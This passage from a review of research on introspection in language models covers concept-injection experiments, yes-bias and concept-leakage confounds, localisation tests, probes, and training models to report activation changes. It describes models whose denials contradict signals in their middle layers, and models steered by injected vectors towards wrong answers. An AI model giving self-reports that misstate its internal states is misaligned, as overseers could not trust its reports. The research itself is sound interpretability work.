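A model could appear to detect an injected concept only because the concept vector makes it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The injections did not make it say yes more often.

Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers can hide a bias. Before the softmax, a model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. What matters here is the gap between two of them:

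L = logit(yes) − logit(no)

If yes and no are the only options, the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Suppose an injection adds 4 to L on both of these questions:

| Question | L before | P(yes) before | L after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.00005 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |

The push is the same on both questions, but it changes only the second answer. A tester who counted answers would see no bias on the first question and would mistake the change on the second for detection.

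Sridharan therefore compared changes in L in 14 open-weight models. On average, injection moved the detection question about as far towards yes as it moved factual questions (difference 0.013, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163). But the difference varied widely between models, from −2.83 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to +4.14 in one with 1.7 billion. With so much variation among 14 models, the interval is too narrow to describe models in general, presumably because the calculation counts many injections into the same model as independent evidence.

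Sridharan suggests that injection makes models less certain, which isn't quite the same as biasing them towards yes. L tended to move towards zero, so models became less confident in answering no to "Is the Earth flat?", and several also became less confident in answering yes to "Is the Earth round?" The results were less consistent when Sridharan asked whether the trial was a control trial with no injection. A model that detected the injection should have moved towards no. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model did, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model moved strongly towards yes.

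A loss of certainty can by itself raise a model's chance of answering yes to 50% at most, so it can't fully explain a detection rate above that. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a rate of 53.9% at the best layer of Qwen3-235B.

They also measured L inside the network, expressed as the ratio of the probabilities of yes and no. On simple questions whose answer is no, injection made yes less likely relative to no, the opposite of what Sridharan's account predicts. The bias may depend on the model, or on whether the researcher reads L inside the network or at its output.

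Even a model with no general bias toward saying yes may have one on questions about strange experiences. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with questions that resembled the original but had an obvious answer. They asked whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its yes answers about itself at those layers are not evidence of detection. At one of the better layers and a high injection strength, it said yes to the hands question 29% of the time and to the cow question 16.3% of the time.

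Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at that layer, which averaged 53.9% across strengths. The comparison is rough because the strengths differ, but it suggests that bias might account for about half of the apparent detections. Lederman and Mahowald don't estimate this share, but they conclude that the effect holds up against these controls at layers like this one.

In smaller models, a general shift towards answering "yes" may explain all the yes answers. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that it did for Llama 3.1 8B. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking where in the text they made the change, because a shift towards "yes" doesn't favour any particular location.

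*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injection shifted the answers to control questions less than the answer to the detection question. The researchers could also tell from the model's output which of nine concepts they had injected, and a general push towards yes would not reveal that. However, this second result could have another explanation, which applies to all the correct names in these experiments.

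### Does the vector supply its own name?

A vector for "oceans" makes the word "oceans" more likely, whatever the model is writing. Once a model has written "Yes, the injected thought is about", the sentence needs a noun, and the vector makes "oceans" a likely one. Sridharan calls this concept leakage. The report would be true and would depend on the injected state, but only in the same way as Lindsey's example, "I am thinking about love".

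Lindsey tried to rule out one version of this, in which the vector makes the model more likely to talk about oceans and saying yes lets it do so. He changed the question so that the model had to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. Claude could now mention oceans either way, but its success rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials. This is good evidence that Claude wasn't saying yes just to bring up the concept, but it doesn't show where the concept's name came from once Claude had said yes.

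Sridharan's mismatch test doesn't require the model to name the injected concept. The experimenter asks about one concept, as in "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and injects either the "oceans" vector or an unrelated one, such as "masquerades". A model that can identify the injected concept should answer yes more often when it matches the question. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. However, the test used seven layers and five injection strengths, so pooling the results could hide an ability that exists only at the best layer. The result also isn't evidence that models can't detect injections, since a model that detects an injection without identifying its content would respond to both vectors alike.

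*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, includes a simpler control. On the main trials, the model names the main object in an image, says whether it detects an injected thought, and names the thought. On the control trials, the experimenter still injects the vector but asks for the object and "the first single word that comes to your mind right now". If injecting "bread" produces "bread" on 12% of both control and main trials, leakage can explain all the correct names. If it produces "bread" on 12% of control trials but 30% of main trials, the question about injected thoughts must have raised the rate.

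Researchers can also stop the injection before the model starts writing. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, detection was almost unchanged, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at the later layers. They infer that the model first detects an injection and identifies the concept afterwards, from the vector's continued effect.

Their data only partly support this. At the earlier layers they tested, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Qwen also distinguished itself most clearly from another model at these layers, so the layers with the best evidence for detection have the weakest evidence for leakage during writing.

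Stopping early doesn't entirely prevent leakage either. Attention heads can still draw on the altered positions in the prompt, which may make the concept's name more likely without the model recognizing anything. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection to the nine-concept result from Pearson-Vogel's team, which also came from injections into earlier text. It applies to the lightning experiment too. Gurnee and colleagues point out that Claude said "lightning" only where its reply had to name the thought. That rules out an urge to say "lightning" at every opportunity, but not a weaker urge that would show up only where the reply called for a noun.

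### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald think that detection is often real and naming mostly isn't. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and scored detection and naming separately among the coherent answers. The ranges below run from the worst layer to the best:

| Model | Detection | Correct naming | Yes on sham trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
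| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When the models named a wrong concept, it was usually unrelated to the right one. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the content, you would expect more related guesses, such as "lake" for "ocean" or "toast" for "bread".

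Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In one, the researchers made the model reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." to the explanation of the experiment, then injected "bread". This hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. Without an injection, this reply never led either model to claim it had detected a thought.

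The other experiment measured how far into the response each answer appeared. Qwen often answered yes or no with its first word. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct names came after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald think the model defaults to "apple" unless the vector has had time to push it towards the right word.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice that something has affected them and then fill in a plausible cause. The comparison fits the wrong guesses of "apple" well, but those guesses show only what a model does when it can't identify a concept. A model that sometimes identified the concept correctly and otherwise defaulted to "apple" would also say "apple" most of the time. That would be harder to reconcile with the correct names coming late, though a model might need longer to identify a concept than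 to notice one.

The default guess may sometimes describe something real. When Gurnee and colleagues found "elephant" in the lens before Claude named it, Claude was reporting a word that was already active, although nobody had injected it. "Apple" and "elephant" were also the most common false alarms in a version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Qwen, however, seems to make up its guess of "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald asked it the question without an injection, the probability of "apple" did not exceed 0.014% at any layer.

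If a model says "I notice a thought about apples" when the planted thought was about something else, a tester who scores the sentence as a single claim will mark it all wrong, even if the model did notice something. But someone asking for an attention report usually wants to know what the model had in mind, and only "about apples" describes that.

### Prompts that mimic an injection

If models detect injections without knowing their content, they could be detecting interference with their activations or just anything unusual. Lindsey's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because something unusual happens in every injection trial and in no sham trial.

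Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they made the text strange but did not alter the activations. Just before the question, the user's message tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. The researchers tested several open-weight models, using for each the layer and strength at which it best detected real injections.

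When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they reproduced Lindsey's pattern, and Llama did much better than Claude had. But both models also labelled many of the strange prompts as injections. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread might reasonably choose "someone put a thought in my mind" over "nothing happened".

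Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose injection too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result when there were only two options, also failed.

With three answers to choose from, Qwen mostly failed to separate the two kinds of unusual trial from the ordinary ones, though it had managed this with two answers. A pure anomaly detector should be able to do this in both cases. The longer list of options may have confused Qwen or led it to favor one of them. The three-answer results still undermine the claim that the models recognize interference with their activations, but they are weaker evidence that the models detect anomalies instead.

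Singh and colleagues also concede that recognizing where a thought came from is different from knowing what it is. A model could correctly report that it is thinking about bread but be wrong about whether a researcher put the thought there. For an attention report, a thought's content usually matters more than its origin, but the open models are worst at naming the content.

### Planted concepts and ordinary ones

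A concept that arises naturally fits with whatever else the model is processing. For example, a request for a sandwich recipe leads the model to represent bread. To plant the concept instead, an experimenter adds the same vector at one position after another in a conversation unrelated to bread, at a strength chosen because the model reacts to it. The experimenter also tells the model to look for a planted concept.

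vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a post about the *Latent Introspection* study, reason that if models can detect injected concepts, they can presumably also access the activations that occur naturally. This doesn't follow if models succeed by noticing that something doesn't fit. In the sandwich recipe there is nothing out of place to notice, so a model with a perfect detector of misfits could still be unable to say that it was thinking about bread.

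A model that misses 80% of injections might still report its ordinary thoughts quite well, because an injection can put the network into a state that training did not prepare it to describe. Lindsey acknowledges that the setting is unnatural and that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal use.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to normal use because it doesn't mention injected thoughts. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked about it. Claude normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, Claude said it had meant the word. So Claude seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. But it may only be checking whether "bread" fits what came before, which wouldn't require it to recognize a thought as its own.

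In the sport experiment, Claude picked soccer without any injection of the concept. The swap shows that its answer depends on what the lens finds. But the model's task was to name the sport it had just picked, and it could do that without being able to describe what it holds in mind while doing something else.

### Results across many models

In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, Shiller replicated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined whether models give inaccurate answers because they have learned to deny that AI systems have mental states, and tested how much could be explained without introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy". Other explanations can account for much of what looked like introspection, and he thinks they generally weaken the case for it but don't settle the matter.

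That verdict depends partly on prior expectations. Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection, so evidence with another possible explanation counts for little. Someone who expected introspection would be less troubled by the same results.

Even studies of the same model disagree. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in a model that Lederman and Mahowald report detecting up to 31.7% of injections. Differences in layer, strength or scoring rule could explain this. Lederman and Mahowald needed strengths of 7 to 10 for Llama but only 3.5 to 6 for Qwen, so an experiment limited to the lower range might well have missed the effect. The paper that found no effect suggests instead that Anthropic's training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks.

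Outsiders can't test that suggestion, because injecting a concept requires access to a model's activations and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Singh and colleagues say this is why they could not try their misleading prompts on the models Lindsey used. Outsiders also can't measure how far an injection shifts Claude's logits on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", where Lindsey counted only the answers. Shiller argues that, since simpler explanations cover much of the evidence from open models, it is now up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different.

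## Asking where a change was made or whether an attention head was altered

A general push towards "yes" can't help a model identify where an injection was made. If the experimenter alters one of five numbered sentences, a model with no information about the change will be right 20% of the time.

These localisation tests alter the content a model holds at one place in the text, and the correct answer is that place. The model reports where something changed, which is a narrower claim than "I was focusing on the third sentence."

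### Which sentence?

In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) told models that a researcher could inject thoughts, then showed them five short sentences such as "The dog barks loudly." Godet also wrote the start of the model's reply, which claimed to detect a thought and ended with the word "SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply a number. Godet added a concept vector to every token of one sentence and repeated the trial with each of the other four, so a model that always answered "3" would score exactly 20%.

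Models began to beat chance at around 1 billion parameters and generally improved with size. Gemma 3 27B got 49 of 50 predictions right (98%) when Godet made the change at layer 18 of 62, which was the best result from a search over layers. The best layers for this task were early in the network, whereas Claude was best at naming injected concepts when they were injected about two thirds of the way through.

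In *Detecting the Disturbance*, a later version of *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, pick the altered sentence from ten, so chance was 10%. The model's yes answers did not indicate whether anything had been injected, but it was much better at finding the altered sentence. Its accuracy was 88% for changes at layer 2, 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, using the best strength for each layer. For changes at layer 11 or later, it did no better than chance.

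They also gave the model two sentences with the same concept injected at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for one answer would cancel out. For injections at layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time with strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% with strengths of 2 and 6. For injections at layers 15 to 30, it averaged 47%, compared with 50% for chance.

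Hahami and colleagues think late changes fail because the model has too few layers left to turn them into an answer. In a version with five sentences, they altered layer 2 and read off the model's most likely answer after each later layer. It was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. But they used the same range of strengths at every layer, and activations usually grow through the network, so late changes may also fail because they are smaller relative to the existing activations.

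### What a correct location shows

Godet argued that high accuracy on this task can't be faked. A commenter on the post suggested that the vector might make the model choose the altered sentence whatever the question. Godet then asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" with the same injections, and the model chose the altered sentence no more often than chance. But another commenter found that Qwen 2.5 14B picked out the altered sentence at least as often when asked which sentence was the most abstract as it did on the original task. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. If so, the model could find the altered sentence by how abstract it seems, as it might pick out a sentence full of typos.

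In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested changes that carried no meaning. They either set random entries of the activations to zero (dropout) or added random noise throughout one of two sentences, then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached about 80% accuracy or more at some perturbation strength, and most reached 100%. For most of the models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that the model was just choosing the less probable sentence.

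The researchers also asked the models easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals, to check whether they would name the altered sentence whatever the question. Each model had a range of alteration strengths at which it could locate the change and still answer more than 95% of these questions correctly.

This control is weak because it uses easy questions. "Is the Earth flat?" is a weak control for a push towards "yes" for the same reason. A push towards the altered sentence's label may be too small to change the answer to an easy question, but large enough to change which sentence the model says was altered. Questions without a clear answer, such as Godet's question about preference, are a better control.

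A correct location can come from the ordinary working of attention. Suppose a head gives five sentences equal scores, so that each gets a weight of 0.20. If an injection raises the score of the third sentence by 2, its weight rises to

e² / (e² + 4) = 7.39 / 11.39 ≈ 0.65

The head now copies mostly from sentence 3, and if what it copies includes the sentence's number, the model will answer "3". In Llama, every head in the layer just after the injection shifted its attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. As in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the answer depends on a real internal change but doesn't require the model to represent its own attention, because the altered position itself draws the heads' attention.

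In ordinary text, the word a model relied on may not stand out in this way, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could report, for example, that it relied on the word "not" when it labelled a film review.

### Information that is there before the model can report it

If locating a change is this simple, the information should be easy to find inside the network. Rubin and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. They injected a vector into the activations of one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had been altered, so random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the position where the model was about to answer. Half of the injected vectors represented concepts and half were random directions,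 all four times the size of a typical activation at the layer where they were injected.

| Stage of training | Layer altered | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a probe could read the location almost perfectly, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. This may be partly because a model at this stage can hardly follow any question. The probe also learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. By the end of its initial training, the model could report the location fairly well, before any of the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Fornasiere and colleagues also found above-chance localisation in a base model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and more than 95% accuracy at every later stage.

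The drop from 89.6% to 37.7% shows how much a score can depend on the experimenter's choice of layer. Rubin and colleagues scaled their injections to each layer's activations and still saw a large drop, which suggests that differences in relative strength don't fully explain why late injections fail in Llama.

Even an untrained network carries some of this information. At the start of OLMo's training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered a sentence in networks with random weights and asked no question. With a stronger injection, a probe just after the list of sentences identified the altered one 31.5% of the time, and a probe 256 tokens later did so 21.5% of the time. When the researchers stopped later positions from attending to the altered sentence, the change did not reach those positions.

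So the trace doesn't require self-monitoring or training, but the model does have to learn to turn it into a sentence number. The probe results show that a model could pass this test with very little introspection. They don't rule out introspection, and they don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe.

### Training models to report injections

Models that do badly at these tasks can learn to do better. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained three small Llama models on lists of ten sentences. In each example they injected a vector into one sentence, usually at a randomly chosen layer, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. Training took three rounds of 1,000 examples each. They then tested the models with 50 new concepts and averaged the scores over many layers and injection strengths.

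| Model | Location, before | Location, after | Strength, before | Strength, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Accuracy at locating the change improved a lot for the smallest model, where chance is 10%. It improved less for the other two, perhaps because the researchers injected concept vectors only at layers 0 to 15 during training, which covers all of the 1B model but only about half of each of the others. The 1B model did less well when trained at a single layer (28.2%) or with random noise instead of concept vectors (14.9%).

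The researchers say that the training carried over to comparing strengths, which the models had not practised. When the training also taught the 1B model to name the concept, its average score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But chance is 50%, because the model had to choose one of two sentences, so on average it went from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. A score of 30.2% means that it usually picked the weaker injection, and reversing its answers would have given about 70%. The rise from 49.9% to 100% in its most favourable setting is better evidence that the training carried over. The two larger models already scored 100% in their best settings before training.

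The training examples always contained an injection, so a model trained this way has had no practice at saying that nothing changed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, included examples without an injection. They trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to say whether they had received an injection and to name the concept. Half of the exercises on detecting injections had a concept for the model to report, and others had no injection, random noise that the model should reject, or a prompt suggesting the wrong concept.

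After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9%, and named 71.2% of them correctly. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven models raised a false alarm in the main test.

Detection depended on the direction of the vector. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of vectors made by the method used in training, and did about as well with other methods that gave similar directions. With methods that gave quite different directions, it detected between 1% and 9%, although the vectors were the same size. The researchers conclude that it had learned to recognise a family of directions, not disturbances in general. This may be because the training taught the model to reject random vectors. Ferrara trained a Qwen model to report random directions, and it then recognised new ones.

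Gemma also lost much of its general ability. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the trained adjustment by 10% raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Being able to report an injection also didn't help a model resist it. When the researchers injected vectors pointing to wrong answers, Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time after training, compared with 14.1% before, partly because the original model often produced garbled text under strong injections while the trained one stayed fluent.

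### A test that also alters attention heads

The studies so far add vectors or noise to activations while a model reads. Ferrara's August 2026 study covers a wider range of changes, including changes to attention heads. Ferrara took questions from twelve existing benchmarks and ran each one twice, first normally and then with one internal component altered. The component could be the residual stream at one layer, the output of a single attention head, or a learned feature. Learned features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into parts that people can often interpret.

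There were five questions about each change:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did your computation change? | AUROC of about 0.50 |
| How sure are you? | Separated altered from sham trials in one model |
| Where was the change? | Models mostly declined to answer |
| What kind of thing changed? | No clear departure from chance |
| What did the change remove? | Not scored |

Three controls accompany the questions: sham trials, random changes matched for impact, and a text-only observer. Other researchers usually give their random vectors the same size as the real ones, but a random direction tends to affect the output less than a meaningful one of equal size. Ferrara instead adjusts the random change until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

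JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the change. The result is 0 if they are identical. If the model gives two possible tokens 0.9 and 0.1 before the change and 0.5 each afterwards, the result is about 0.10.

The text-only observer is an unaltered copy of the model being tested. It sees the visible text and answers the same questions about that model. In the main tests, the questions came before the model had written anything, so the observer saw only the benchmark question.

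### What the models answered

Ferrara made over 78,000 measurements on eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The main figure, an AUROC of 0.5007, comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The tests on all eight produced 508 complete pairs, with a pooled d′ of 0.

To show that an effect is absent or tiny, it isn't enough to fail to find one. Ferrara therefore calculated how large an advantage over chance the data could still allow:

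upper bound = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error

The bound is 0.11 percentage points at z = 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error, and 0.15 percentage points under a much stricter standard.

The bound is tight partly because the answers hardly varied. In the tests on all eight models, Qwen answered "no change" on every scorable altered and sham trial, while Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials. The estimate also depends on how Ferrara treats answers the software couldn't interpret. Dropping them gives a d′ of 0.004 for the two models, and counting them as reports of no change gives −0.122.

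Some of the other scores that look like exceptions could come from only one or two yes answers. Gemma-2-9B had the highest d′ of the eight models, 0.531, with an AUROC of 0.511. Two yes answers in 88 altered trials and none in the sham trials would produce exactly those figures. Learned features had a d′ of 0.232 over 192 pairs and an AUROC of 0.5026, which a single yes answer would produce.

GLM-4-9B and Phi-4 reported random changes much more often than intended ones. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of trials with a random change, compared with 7% of trials with the intended alteration and 5% of sham trials. By the formula for yes-or-no answers, its reports separate random changes from sham trials with an AUROC of about 0.67. Phi-4 reported 58% of random changes and 29.5% of intended ones. Ferrara concludes that the reports respond to disturbance and not to the particular component altered.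 But the reports may not show detection at all, because the random changes could have made the models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Ferrara didn't test this by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions under the same changes. Still, the answers do vary with something done to the network, which the headline figure doesn't show.

### The result for attention heads

Ferrara altered attention heads in a further set of tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. These tests made up 19,520 of the measurements and covered changes from layer 8 to layer 31. Across all the kinds of change, detection had an AUROC of 0.5036. The attention-head tests had 212 complete pairs of trials across four heads in layers 8 to 24. Their confidence interval for d′ included zero, and Ferrara gives no separate AUROC for them.

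The attention-head test comes closer to attention weights than any of the other tests, but it doesn't test reports about them. The intervention weakened a head's output after its attention weights were applied, without changing the weights themselves. The model also had to say whether its computation had changed, not which words the head was attending to.

A model could fail this test because the change had too little effect. Mistral has 1,024 heads, and the others may compensate when one is weakened. Ferrara treats a failure to report as weak evidence unless a probe can find the change, but the published probe results are for the residual stream at layer 16. Until someone runs the same check for heads, the result is only weak evidence that models can't tell when a head has been weakened, though it gives no reason to think they can.

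### Probes, a trained model and confidence

For the residual stream, the information was clearly present. Ferrara's probes were 95.8% accurate for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral at layer 16, and at layers 20 and 24 they made no errors on 48 test cases in either model. Ferrara infers that the information remains available where the model would have to form its answer. But these probes averaged over every position in the prompt, including any altered ones. Rubin and colleagues' probe read only the last position, so it is better evidence that a trace of the change reaches that position.

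Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to detect interventions using 400 random directions, and it made no errors on 100 others. Every intervention replaced the activations for the first three tokens at layer 16, so the model may have learned to recognise only that kind of change. Its success does show that the other models didn't fail because of a scoring method that no model could pass.

The untrained Qwen's confidence averaged 0.620 on altered trials and 0.858 on sham trials, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara first presented this result as confidence predicting whether the model's report was correct. According to a correction on the software's page, *OWMI*, the AUROC shows only that confidence differed between altered and sham trials, because the model always said "no" and was therefore correct on every sham trial and wrong on every altered one.

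That difference could help someone monitoring the model, but it isn't necessarily a report about the change. An alteration may make a model less certain about everything, as Sridharan suggested for concept injection. A tester could check this by asking for the model's confidence in an unrelated fact during the same alterations. Qwen also had the best result of eight models on this measure, and the analysis didn't correct for selecting it from the group. The next best, GLM-4-9B, reached only 0.571.

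### Limits of Ferrara's study

The largest model has 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models in which other researchers have reported introspection. For most of the eight models, Ferrara tested one strength at one layer. Three models also gave few usable answers: Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 10 complete pairs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 12 and Llama-3.1-8B 56. The DeepSeek model often ran out of space before it finished reasoning.

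Only Qwen2.5-7B had random changes that closely matched the intended ones in effect, with a difference of about 1%. For Mistral, the random change had 41% more effect than the intended one, and the other six models had random vectors matched only for size. Ferrara had also planned to use a stronger model and a trained classifier as observers, but the main results use only an untrained copy of the same model. This matters less for a negative result, since a model that can't beat a weak observer wouldn't beat a strong one.

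Ferrara didn't score the question about what the change had removed, because silencing part of the residual stream doesn't remove a concept with a name, so there was no right answer to compare with. Ferrara also tried to test whether models would mention a change without being asked, but the 1,344 measurements produced no pairs that could be scored.

### Why both sets of results can be right

Both sets of results can hold for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B found the altered sentence up to 88% of the time in the test by Hahami and colleagues, but in Ferrara's test it separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.482, where 0.5 is chance. Fornasiere and colleagues also found that it could locate dropout and noise, but it did worse than most other models when they showed it one sentence and asked whether that sentence had been perturbed.

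A model can locate a changed sentence by comparing it with the unaltered sentences in the same prompt, and attention is well suited to picking out the one that differs. To report whether anything has changed at all, the model needs information about what its activations are normally like, and its threshold for answering "yes" must be low enough for the evidence to meet. A model with an extremely high threshold will answer "no" every time, but may still choose the right sentence when it has to name one.

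The changes also differed. Rubin and colleagues applied the vector behind the 88% result to a whole sentence at layer 2, and they estimate that it was about twice as large as a typical activation. Ferrara's main tests altered layer 16, where Llama would probably have failed the sentence question as well, since its accuracy had already fallen to chance for changes at layer 11.

Ferrara asked the models for the number of the layer where the change was made. In 967 of 1,184 trials they answered that they couldn't name one, and they gave a number in only 88. An attention head can copy sentence numbers from the prompt, but the text doesn't show which layer is which, so a model would have to have learned to connect layer numbers with its own activity.

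Ferrara's negative result doesn't hold for every yes-or-no question either. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked about a single sentence, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time without a perturbation. At the highest perturbation strengths, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. Answers to unrelated questions did not shift towards yes in the same way. But the perturbations affected every layer, and the models were mostly larger than Ferrara's.

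A direct comparison would apply Ferrara's alterations to one of two passages and ask the model which passage was affected. The experimenter could weaken one attention head's output only while the model reads the first passage, after checking with a probe that the change is detectable where the answer begins. If the model named the right passage but still denied that anything had changed, its denials would reflect how it answers yes-or-no questions rather than a lack of information.

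## When the report and the behaviour disagree

A model may report noticing no change when a probe can detect one in its activations, or it may describe doing a sum by a method it did not use. The report is often at fault in such cases, but the behaviour or the internal reading can also mislead. Sometimes the report and the evidence that seems to contradict it are both accurate, but about different parts of the model.

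### A denial that the middle layers contradict

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could report a concept it still held after the injection had stopped. They added the concept to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64 while it read the first message and a fixed reply. They then removed the concept, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and began its answer with "The answer is". They measured the probability of "yes" instead of collecting written answers.

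That probability was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% on sham trials, so in ordinary use the model would deny almost every injection. The researchers then applied the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. It treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one and converts its residual stream into word probabilities. On injected trials, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 and approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, where the gap between injected and sham trials was widest. The last two or three layers then lowered it again.

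The denial is misleading about what information the model has available. The same was true of Ferrara's Qwen model, which always answered "no" but with less confidence when its activations had changed. The reading at layer 60 comes from an unfinished stage of a calculation, so it isn't the model's true opinion either. Later layers may reverse it for a good reason, for instance if the model leans towards "yes" at that stage on many questions. A tester can check this by reading the same layers during unrelated questions.

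The results depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added the abstract of Lindsey's study and a document explaining how a transformer could carry information about its earlier states forward, the rate of "yes" answers rose to 39.9% after an injection but was only 0.8% without one. The average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate rose from 50.1% to 69.6%, where 50% is chance.

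Results from other prompts complicate the explanation that the model needed to learn that introspection was possible. In one version, the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept, and asked whether it detected this. With the same document, it scored 84%. Its "yes" answers counted as hits even though no retraining had taken place, so the model was not identifying what the researchers had done to it. In another version, they asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The model scored 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. The informative document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 75.2% to 37.9%.

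Of these questions, the one about salience comes closest to asking for an attention report, because it concerns what the model has in mind rather than what a researcher did to it. It is also the easiest to answer without any self-monitoring, since an injected concept is more prominent, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. The 39.9% is also hard to interpret because, although injection hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, it raised "yes" answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection.

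### How a model arrives at "no"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test why the last layers suppress the signal. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such denials in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 38% of the injections with no false alarms. To trace what happened between the injection and the model's answer, they used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate part of a layer and break its computation into features.

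They found two kinds of feature. The first kind, which they call gates, push the answer towards "No". Gates are most active when nobody has injected anything, and become less active when an injection is strong, even if its direction is reversed. The second kind, evidence carriers, number in the hundreds of thousands and sit in earlier layers. Each responds to injections in a particular direction and slightly weakens the gates.

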